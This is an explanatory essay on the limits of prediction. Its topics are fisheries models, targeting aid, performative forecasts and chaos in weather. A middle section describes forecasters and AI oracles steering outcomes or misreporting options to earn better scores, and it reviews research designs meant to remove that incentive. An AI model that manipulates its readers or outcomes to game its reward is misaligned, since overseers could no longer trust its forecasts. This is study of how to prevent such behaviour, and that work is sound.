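The first example is a simulated fishery. The manager wants good catches of striped bass and herring, but also wants to protect cormorants, which eat herring. The manager can count the bass and cormorants but not the herring, and must set a fixed level of fishing at the start. The simulation has three competing species of herring, which two simplified models treat as one. Model A otherwise keeps the food web as it is, while Model B also leaves out that bass eat herring.

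Model A forecasts bass and cormorant numbers accurately well into the future. But the fishing policy that looks best according to model A makes both species decline steadily and achieves only 38% of the attainable value. Model B's forecasts are far too high for bass and too low for cormorants, yet the policy based on it achieves nearly the maximum value.

A second example, with a single species of fish, shows how this can happen. If the manager values future catches as much as present ones, the best policy is to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the surplus. Suppose a stock of N fish grows each year by rN(1 − N/K), where r is a growth rate and K is the largest stock the water can support. Growth is fastest when N = K/2, whatever r is. A model with the right K and twice the true r would predict growth badly but lead to the right policy. A model that follows the true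 growth curve closely but peaks at too small a stock would give good forecasts and lead to overfishing.

Boettiger's manager has two models of these kinds. Model 1's growth curve is far from the true one but peaks at the right stock size, while model 2's curve is close to the true one but peaks at too small a stock. A manager who uses model 2 sees low stocks and poor catches every year, exactly as the model predicts, and so has no reason to doubt it. The policy also keeps the stock small, so the manager never sees the larger stocks at which the model's errors would be easier to notice.

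In one simulation, learning from experience made things worse. The manager started out 99% sure of model 1 and updated this belief each year by comparing the forecasts with the observed stock. After one year, almost all of the manager's confidence had moved to model 2, and both the catches and the stock then stayed lower than if the manager had ignored the data. With 42 candidate models instead of two, the result was somewhat better but still worse than not learning.

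This seems to contradict a basic theorem of decision theory, which implies that free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker on average. Let U be the payoff, a the action and m the message that the decision-maker receives. Then

average over m of [max over a of E(U | a, m)] ≥ max over a of E(U | a)

The left side is the expected payoff of choosing the best action after hearing the message, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing without hearing it. The left side can't be smaller, because a person who hears the message can ignore it.

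But the theorem uses the decision-maker's own probabilities on both sides of its comparison. It implies better results in practice only if those probabilities are sound, and they cannot be if they leave out the truth. Boettiger's manager considers only two models, both wrong, and learns from the data to favour the one that forecasts better. If the true model were included, it would forecast at least as well as either of them, so with enough data the manager would come to trust it and adopt the policy based on it, which is the best one.

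Real managers never have the true model, so Boettiger recommends considering a wide range of models and sometimes trying a policy that none of them favours. For example, a manager who cut the fishing quota for a few years would let the stock grow and might discover that model 2 was wrong. The manager would give up some catches and might learn nothing. Boettiger's simulations prove that the trap can occur, but not how often it does.

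### Better forecasts or more places

Even when the forecasts are good and the help works, an organisation may not have enough help for everyone who needs it. It can then spend its money on better forecasts, to direct help to the right people, or on helping more people.

In Wisconsin, better forecasts would have added little. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on information about individual students, schools and districts, and another on information about schools and districts alone. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. If help added 5 percentage points to the chances of anyone who wasn't already almost certain to graduate, it would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group.

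This argument assumes that the help works equally well in both groups, which nobody has shown. The simpler model also misses struggling students in good schools. But it supports helping whole schools instead, since five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and money for smaller classes or better buildings goes to schools anyway. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the finding depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts are divided by income, and may not hold in a place like New York City.

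Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give a more general way to compare the two options. They consider an agency that wants to find the people who are worst off, such as the 15% of jobseekers who will be out of work for longest. The agency can interview only a limited share of everyone on its books, and it interviews those with the worst forecasts. The value of the system is the share of the people in need whom it finds. The quality of the forecasts is R², the fraction of the variation in outcomes that they explain, which runs from 0 for useless forecasts to 1 for perfect ones. The researchers then define

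prediction-access ratio = (gain from a small increase in capacity) / (gain from an equally small increase in R²)

If the ratio is 2, the agency finds twice as many extra people by adding one percentage point of capacity as by adding one point of R². It should therefore expand its capacity unless a point of capacity costs more than twice as much as a point of R².

Suppose that 15% of people are in need, the agency can interview 15% of the population, and R² is 0.15. In the researchers' simplified model, where outcomes and forecast errors both follow bell curves, the next person on the agency's list has about a 24.5% chance of being in need. Interviewing another 1% of the population therefore finds another 0.245/0.15, or about 1.6%, of the people in need. Raising R² from 0.15 to 0.16 finds only about another 0.7%, so the extra interviews find about 2.4 times as many people as the better forecast.

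The ratio is above 1 in most situations real agencies face. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove this for any R² between 0.15 and 0.85, when between 3% and 50% of people are in need and the agency can interview no more people than are in need. The ratio becomes very large when capacity is very small. If 15% of people are in need and an agency can interview only 3%, it will miss at least four fifths of those in need, even with perfect forecasts.

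Improving forecasts is the better investment in two situations. If R² is close to zero, the agency is choosing people almost at random, and a slightly better forecast helps a lot. If R² is close to one and the agency can interview exactly as many people as are in need, a small improvement removes most of the few remaining mistakes.

The researchers tested these results on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their forecasts of how long people would stay unemployed had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for forecasts of people's lives. An employment office that interviewed 10% of new jobseekers would have found 28% of those who went on to be unemployed for more than a year. It would have found 56% by interviewing 25%, and three quarters by interviewing about 40%. The researchers then tried a much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. It found only 1% to 8% fewer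 of the people in need, so an office could make up the difference by interviewing a few more people.

All this assumes that finding people in need is what matters and that interviewing someone who doesn't need help does no harm. If the help doesn't work, as may be the case in Wisconsin, neither better forecasts nor more interviews will do much good.

### The cost of waiting

Forecasts usually improve as information comes in, but waiting for a better forecast can mean that help comes too late for the people who most need it. Suppose a city has 1,000 tenants in difficulty and can give 100 of them a grant that prevents eviction for good. One hundred of the tenants face a 50% chance of eviction every month, and the other 900 face almost none. Today the city's forecasts are rough, and only 60 of its grants would go to tenants at high risk. If the city waits a month, it will know exactly who those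 tenants are, but 50 of them will already have lost their homes, so it can help only the remaining 50, fewer than the 60 it could have helped today.

If the monthly risk were 5% instead of 50%, only about five of the 100 would be evicted during the wait. The city could still reach the other 95, so the delay would be worthwhile.

Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, study this trade-off in a more general model. Each person has a fixed probability p of failing in each period, for example by being evicted or dropping out of school. Each period, the planner observes whether each remaining person shows a sign of trouble, and ranks people by how many signs they have shown. Estimates for each individual improve over time, but the ranking as a whole can get worse. Only a fraction 1 − p of the people with risk p remain after each period, so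 those with the highest risk disappear fastest. They were also the easiest to tell apart from everyone else, so the people who remain are more alike and therefore harder to rank correctly.

The researchers show that, after t periods, one more period can improve the ranking only if, roughly,

Var(p) / (1 − average p)² < C / t

where Var(p) is the variance of the risks among the people who remain and C is a constant. The left side reflects the loss from people leaving, which is larger when risks are more unequal. The right side reflects the gain from another observation, which shrinks as observations accumulate. The formula relies on several approximations and leaves out a correction that fades over time.

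How long to wait also depends on the budget. A planner with few grants wants to give them to the clearest cases, and another observation helps to identify them. A planner with many grants will help most people who have shown any sign of trouble, so another observation changes fewer decisions and the delay is harder to justify. In the researchers' six-period example, in which help always works, waiting from the first period to the second is never worthwhile when risks are very unequal, but it is worthwhile when they are less unequal and the budget is small. In simulations based on dropout rates in a national survey of US students, the best time to help was also earlier when the budget was larger.

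Shirali and colleagues don't recommend acting early in every case. They assume that a person's risk stays the same until they get help, and they don't account for the planner learning which kind of help works by trying it on a few people first. In the eviction example, the city would do better to hold some grants back if new tenants were likely to get into difficulty later.

Good early forecasts make it easier to act early. Wisconsin produces its graduation forecasts when students are in fifth to eighth grade. But Perdomo and colleagues argue that schools and districts differ so much that the state could predict graduation reliably when children first enrol, and could direct extra resources to those at risk years earlier.

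## Can announcing a forecast change what happens?

Announcing a forecast can change what happens if the outcome depends on how people respond, as it does for traffic but not for weather. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers may switch to that road and make it busy. Announcing the forecast is then an action that gives the forecaster some influence over the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability p. Let f(p) be the event's true probability once people have heard the announcement, which is P(Y | do(announce p)) in the earlier notation. For rain, f(p) does not depend on p. For a traffic jam, f(p) falls as p rises, because drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy. For a bank run, f(p) rises with p, because depositors who expect a run rush to withdraw their money before the bank runs out.

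### When a correct announcement exists

If a forecast of p is announced, the true probability of the outcome becomes f(p). The forecast is self-consistent when f(p) = p, so that it is still right after people have reacted to it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that no public forecast of the economy could be self-consistent, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's work on election forecasts showed that his conclusion was too strong. A self-consistent forecast must exist if f is continuous, that is, if a tiny change in the announced probability never makes the true probability jump.

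For a single probability, the proof uses the gap f(p) − p. This gap cannot be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no probability is above 1. Since the gap is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

If the response does jump, there may be no correct announcement. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which officials impose social distancing if the announced chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. The outbreak always happens unless they impose distancing, which always prevents it. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that otherwise well-behaved model economies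 can also have no correct public prediction, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster can find it only by knowing how people will respond and how far they will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, argues that knowing how far people will believe it matters most when they copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. When enough people do the opposite of what they expect from others, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be jammed, they correct their expectations after each mistake. Traffic then settles at a level that the forecaster can predict without knowing how many drivers listen to the forecast.

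### Two correct forecasts for one bank

Suppose depositors ignore any announced chance of a run below 30%, and a run then has a probability of 5%. If they hear 30% or more, many of them withdraw their money, and the probability rises to 70%. Only 5% and 70% are self-consistent forecasts. Both are calibrated, so calibration doesn't determine which one to announce. By the measure introduced earlier, the forecaster has a control of 0.65 over whether the bank suffers a run, and can use it while announcing only calibrated forecasts.

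A reward for accuracy can decide the matter for the wrong reason. The Brier penalty, a common way to score forecasts, is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the announcement affects the outcome, the average penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part is the forecast's error, which is zero for a self-consistent forecast. The second part is the uncertainty that remains when the forecast is right, which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the 70% forecast. A forecaster who wants a low penalty will announce 5%, which is also better for the bank. But if a panic made a run 99% likely instead of 70%, the penalty for announcing 99% would be 0.0099, and the same forecaster would minimize the penalty by starting the panic.

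If depositors respond smoothly to the forecast, there is usually a third self-consistent forecast between the other two. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank for which 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. The middle one is unstable. If a newspaper announces 65%, the true probability becomes 66%. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match the true probability, the forecast ends up at 90%, or at 10% if it started at 55%.

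Self-fulfilling forecasts can also help people coordinate. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving and became a schedule that chipmakers planned around, because each expected to fall behind if it missed the target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

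### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (2020) brought these questions into machine learning. A prediction is performative when making it changes what it predicts. The paper distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. A model is stable if, once it is released, no other model would do better on the resulting data. It is optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own release would produce.

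Suppose that fans hurry to buy tickets when they hear that a concert will probably sell out, so that announcing a probability p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. The only self-consistent, or stable, forecast is 80%, since 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and its average Brier penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster announces 90%, the true probability rises to 82%. The forecast is now 8 percentage points too high, but the result is easier to predict, and the average penalty falls to 0.08² + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.154, the lowest possible. The 90% forecast is therefore optimal, but only in the sense that it earns the best score.

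Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this kind of gain into learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means changing the world so that it is easier to fit. If the chance of selling out stayed at 80%, announcing 90% would raise the penalty from 0.16 to 0.17. The announcement's effect on the fans then lowers the penalty to 0.154, a larger change than the increase from exaggerating.

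Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models, which leads towards stable forecasts. In the concert example, a forecaster who starts by announcing 50% sees concerts sell out 74% of the time. The forecaster then announces 74%, sees 78.8%, and soon gets very close to 80%. Each round cuts the distance to 80% by four fifths, because a change in the announcement moves the true probability by only a fifth as much. The 2020 paper proved that retraining converges in general if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape.

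Once a forecaster reaches a stable point, the data give them no reason to change the forecast, even if a different one would lead to much better results. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) therefore look for conditions under which a forecaster can find the best forecast directly. Like the fishery manager who never saw a large stock, a forecaster at a stable point has to try a different forecast to learn what effect it would have.

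*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that calibration is easier to achieve than the early debate suggested, but also less useful. A forecaster can always find approximately calibrated forecasts efficiently from data, even if people's responses change abruptly, as long as the forecaster can partly randomize the announcements. In the outbreak example, suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 49% and 51%. An outbreak follows every 49% announcement and none follows a 51% announcement, but the forecaster still passes a test that groups together all forecasts near 50%, because outbreaks follow half of them.

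Perdomo also proves that a calibrated forecaster can be the least accurate one available. Suppose people trust a forecaster so completely that the event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces, so f(p) = p. Every announcement is then calibrated, but announcing 50% gives a Brier penalty of 0.25, the highest possible here, while announcing 0% or 100% gives a penalty of zero.

### How much can a platform steer its users?

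The gain from steering depends on how strongly people respond. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power over its users as

performative power = max over a of the average over users of E[distance between z and z(a)]

Here z is what a user does now, and z(a) is what that user would do if the firm took action a, such as changing its ranking of videos. The distance might be the difference in hours watched. They prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little from steering users, so it may as well learn from existing data. In their model, a monopoly can have a lot of power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none, because users can leave.

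The definition counts any change in behaviour, whether or not the firm could foresee it, so it measures influence more than control. But a platform can randomly show different versions to different users, measure how each one affects behaviour, and then choose the version that has the effect it wants.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for web search, where the ranking is in effect a forecast of which results people will want. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results over five months. The extension hid each page for about 40 milliseconds while it made the changes, and in early tests users gave no sign of noticing them. The researchers analysed 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

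The top result normally received 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and fell by 27 percentage points when the extension moved it down two places. Google therefore has a control of at least 0.27 over whether an average search leads to a click on that result. The participants may not be typical, because the researchers had contacted them personally, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain as part of an antitrust case against Google.

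Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine judged its rankings by clicks, nearly any of these rankings would therefore seem correct. Quality still mattered, because Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension moved them there.

Predictions can come to look accurate without anyone trying to make them so. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) had 201 people choose, in each of five rounds, between taking box B alone and taking both boxes, A and B. Box A always held $1. The researchers told participants that box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In fact, one group got the prediction "box B alone" every time and the other got "both boxes" every time. The share of correct predictions rose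 from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds because more and more people in the second group took both boxes. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but these participants kept finding box B empty, which gave them a good reason to take box A too.

### Rewarding forecasters without rewarding steering

Forecasters are usually rewarded with proper scoring rules, such as the Brier penalty, which give honest forecasts the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, when the outcome's probability responds to the forecast in a typical smooth way, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that results from announcing it. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

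For events with two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can keep the error as small as anyone likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the reward for precision must then vary enormously, so a forecaster might earn millions of dollars for precision near 67% and a few cents near 50%. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

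Oesterheld and colleagues also consider training a forecaster to match the outcomes of its previous announcement, without rewarding it for changing them. This removes the incentive to steer outcomes and, under suitable conditions, leads to self-consistent forecasts, but announcements still affect what happens. In the example with two correct forecasts, a forecaster that starts at 20% will settle at 5%, and one that starts at 40% will settle at 70%.

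*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding an oracle's forecasts only when nobody reads them. An oracle is an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, and it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

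Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would have made without the forecast and 60% of the forecast itself. If a company would have made 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, it made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-consistent, because publishing it would have led to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

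For a warning, the right answer may be a forecast of what would happen if the forecast stayed hidden, since people want to know what will happen if they don't react. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of future risks should ideally be self-defeating. But the design works only for questions whose answers a machine can score, and only if nobody can tamper with the scoring. If someone asks whether a treatment works, a doctor must still try it in the cases where the answer stays hidden. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first could then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

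A forecaster can instead give the probability of the outcome under each possible response. In the outbreak example, no single probability is correct, but the forecast "certain without distancing, impossible with it" is correct whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that such conditional forecasts stay correct when announced if the announcement affects the outcome only through the listed responses and no hidden cause affects both the response and the outcome. The officials also need these conditional probabilities to choose an action.

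The forecaster may still have a reason to lie about the options. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the better forecast, and their true chances of success are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster gets an average Brier penalty of 0.25 on the first product. If the forecaster claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the company launches the second, and the accurate 25% forecast for that product gets an average penalty of about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the first product never goes on sale.

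Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, and offer two remedies. The company could pay the forecaster mainly according to how well the launch goes, with a small bonus for accuracy. Or it could penalise only the forecast's error and leave out the unavoidable uncertainty. With n outcomes under the same forecast p and the same action, of which a share s are successes, an unbiased estimate of the squared error is

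(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

In the concert example, this method gives an average penalty of zero for announcing 80% and 0.0064 for announcing 90%, so the forecaster no longer benefits from exaggerating. But the method needs at least two comparable outcomes, so it doesn't work for one-off events. It also gives the bank's forecaster no reason to prefer announcing 5% or 70%, because the penalty for both is zero.

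*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more forecasters compete, so that one can gain only at another's expense. Steering the company towards an easily predicted product then makes the rival's task easier too. The paper proves that this zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence the decision, and that no other way of scoring forecasters jointly does. In a simple simulation, models trained this way didn't learn to steer the decision. The rivals need to be well matched, because a forecaster who knew far more than its rival about one product could still gain from having the company launch it.

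## How does chaos limit what can be predicted?

Forecasts don't affect the weather, but chaos makes it hard to predict. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so a forecaster who measures that state almost perfectly can still be badly wrong soon afterwards.

### The prediction horizon

One simple chaotic system is a rule that involves no chance: take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and subtract 1 if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Suppose a forecaster applies the rule correctly but measures the starting number as 0.301. The error doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.002 to 0.004, and after eight steps the true number is 0.8 while the forecast is 0.056.

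The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which such errors grow. Measured in bits per step, it is the number of times the error doubles per step, so here λ = 1 and the forecaster loses one bit of useful knowledge each step. Someone who knows the first 20 binary digits of the starting number can tell whether each of the first 20 values is above or below 1/2, and after that can only guess.

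An initial error δ₀ grows after t steps to about δ₀ × 2^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

T = log₂(Δ/δ₀) / λ

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the prediction horizon. After that time, a forecast of the particular outcome is no better than long-run statistics.

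Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the horizon very slowly. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds log₂(1000), or about 10, to the top of the fraction, so the horizon extends by about 10/λ steps, whatever the original accuracy. By contrast, the error of a clock that runs slightly fast grows in proportion to time, so setting its rate a thousand times more accurately keeps it useful for a thousand times as long. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes the gains from better measurement of a chaotic system as "logarithmic returns".

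### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how far ahead one can predict the path of a ball bouncing between three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

Let b be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disk. The ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from the line through the centre, where b = R sin θ. If the path is off by a small amount db, the angle is off by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the direction of the rebound is off by twice that. The ball then travels at least a distance L to the next disk, where its path is off by at least

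2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

The last step holds because cos θ is at most 1. With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R = 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and λ is at least 2.3 bits per bounce. After 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

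The table applies the horizon formula to three starting errors, with a tolerable error of 2 cm.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each row is a thousandfold improvement on the one above and adds 4.3 bounces.

Most of Heninger's assumptions help the forecaster. The table is flat and frictionless, the disks are perfect circles, the collisions lose no energy, and the forecaster knows the ball's velocity exactly. Mistakes about any of these would reduce how far ahead the forecaster can predict.

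Heninger's reason for stopping at the width of an atom is less convincing. He appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precise its velocity must be. But the effect shrinks as objects get heavier. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow a starting error of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would make a little over 20 bounces predictable. Rough surfaces and the thermal motion of atoms would spoil the forecast well before that. The exact limit matters little, though, because even a starting error ten million times smaller than an atom adds only about ten predictable bounces.

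The calculation limits how far ahead anyone can predict the motion of a ball that nobody touches, but it doesn't limit how well anyone can play. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, commenters accepted the mathematics but objected to Heninger drawing conclusions about skill from it, since expert players can keep a ball in play for a very long time.

### Why the weather may be worse than pinball

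In pinball, a forecaster who could keep shrinking the initial error could in principle predict as far ahead as they liked, but this may not be possible for weather. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, contrasts two papers by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The model in Lorenz's 1963 paper has three equations and behaves like the doubling rule. In his 1969 paper, he argued that for fluids that move on many scales at once, the horizon stays finite however small the initial error is.

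Forecast errors grow faster at small scales because small things change faster than large ones. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system a thousand kilometres wide double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside those clouds double faster still. An error in an eddy soon causes an error in the cloud around it, and eventually in the storm.

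Palmer illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose the model starts from perfect observations and can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets it represent finer detail, but errors in that detail grow twice as fast, so the forecaster gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

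7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 14 days

Ten halvings make the boxes about a thousand times narrower and bring the total to within ten minutes of 14 days. Further halvings, even with an infinitely powerful computer, would add less than ten minutes altogether.

These are round numbers for illustration, and when Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid flow have this property. Simulations give somewhat longer limits. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites one estimate that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. It also cites experiments that start from almost perfect knowledge, in which errors level off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

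### Do AI weather models escape the limit?

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on many measures of accuracy for weather forecasts up to about ten days ahead, and they run thousands of times faster. Most are trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts its state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, forecasters feed each prediction back into the network.

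These models are chaotic too. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that their errors double every 33 to 37 hours. If errors of every size grew at that rate, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by ten doublings, or about two weeks. A second thousandfold improvement would add another two weeks, whereas on Lorenz's account it would add almost nothing.

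Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested how very small errors grow in Pangu-Weather, an AI model. They ran pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states, then made the differences a thousand times smaller. These tiny differences grew much faster at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz expected, but grew at the usual rate in Pangu-Weather, which would wrongly imply that there is no limit to how far ahead anyone could forecast. For errors as large as today's, Pangu-Weather's error growth was mostly realistic, so the flaw matters little in everyday forecasting.

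Later tests gave similar results. In *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested more models and found that some showed fast early error growth, but only because of numerical noise. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to large ones in all four, as they should, but the models didn't reproduce the rapid early growth of the smallest errors. That comparison covers a single five-day period in June 2021.

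Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing growth to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They first used an artificial system of 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the correct value, and it forecast those variables far better than a network trained on the full data. The first network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their fast-growing errors.

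They then compared the official versions of Pangu-Weather, which use different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed something close to it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may have a simpler cause, since the one-hour version must run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds error.

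Vonich and Hakim drew a bolder conclusion from the same missing growth, suggesting that small errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought and that the AI models may be right. They ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted each starting state to make the forecast better fit the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such data, and they cut the average squared error of ten-day forecasts by 86%. For a subset, the researchers tuned the starting states over 32 days. Those forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5, and their predictions of large-scale pressure patterns met the usual standard of usefulness for 27.5 days.

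Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. The experiment was meant to show that such a state exists. But a starting state can also improve a forecast by cancelling out the model's errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its forecasts improved by at most 21%, on day 4, while GraphCast's improved by 62% on the same day.

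In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself, instead of the starting state, to fit each stretch of weather. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state, so a good fit in hindsight doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When the researchers accepted changes to the starting state only if those changes also helped Pangu-Weather, GraphCast's error reduction fell from 79% to 31%. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because some of it may be overfitting, which means matching details of one particular case that don't apply to others.

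For now, two weeks remains a rough estimate of the limit for a single forecast of day-to-day weather. An average over many forecasts can do better because random errors partly cancel, and Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which such forecasts kept some skill for about 23 days. Forecasting further ahead requires better measurements as well as better models. *HealDA* (2026) makes this point by splitting the growth rate of forecast errors into the weather's own Lyapunov exponent and an extra amount due to the model's faults. A faultless model would remove only the extra amount, so measurement errors would still grow.

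### What remains predictable

Forecasters deal with chaos by running many forecasts, typically 50, from slightly different starting states. If it rains in 15 of them, the chance of rain is roughly 30%. Palmer notes that the spread of the forecasts also shows how predictable the weather is on a given day, since it stays narrow from some starting states and widens quickly from others. Aid agencies send food and medicine before a disaster when the forecast chance of extreme weather passes a threshold they set in advance.

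As a forecast reaches further ahead, the 50 runs spread out until they differ as much as the weather on randomly chosen days in that season. The forecast then gives no more information than the climate records do. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on 10 July three years from now, but the share of rainy July days in past records is a good estimate of the chance of rain.

Some quantities in a system can be predicted further ahead than others. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) argues that AI weather models do badly beyond two weeks largely because they are trained to predict fine detail that is unpredictable that far ahead. Dong and Mengaldo trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It did about as well overall as the leading European physics-based system, and better on several measures in weeks 5 and 6.

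A model that predicts next week's weather well may still get the long-run statistics wrong. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight leading AI models forward for a year. Some produced impossible values, and some failed to reproduce the seasons.

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics are unpredictable. In the first, the statistics drift unpredictably, so past records are a poor guide because the system that produced them has changed. The changes that greenhouse gases are causing in weather statistics don't qualify, because physics gives a good idea of their direction.

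In the second case, the system has several regimes, and its starting state determines which one it ends up in. For example, a pinball table might have two separate chambers, with the ball's first 20 bounces determining which one it enters for good. An observer could learn how the ball behaves in each chamber, but before the launch could at best give a probability for each. Heninger and Johnson add that some patterns may hold even in these cases, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy divides between large and small swirls.

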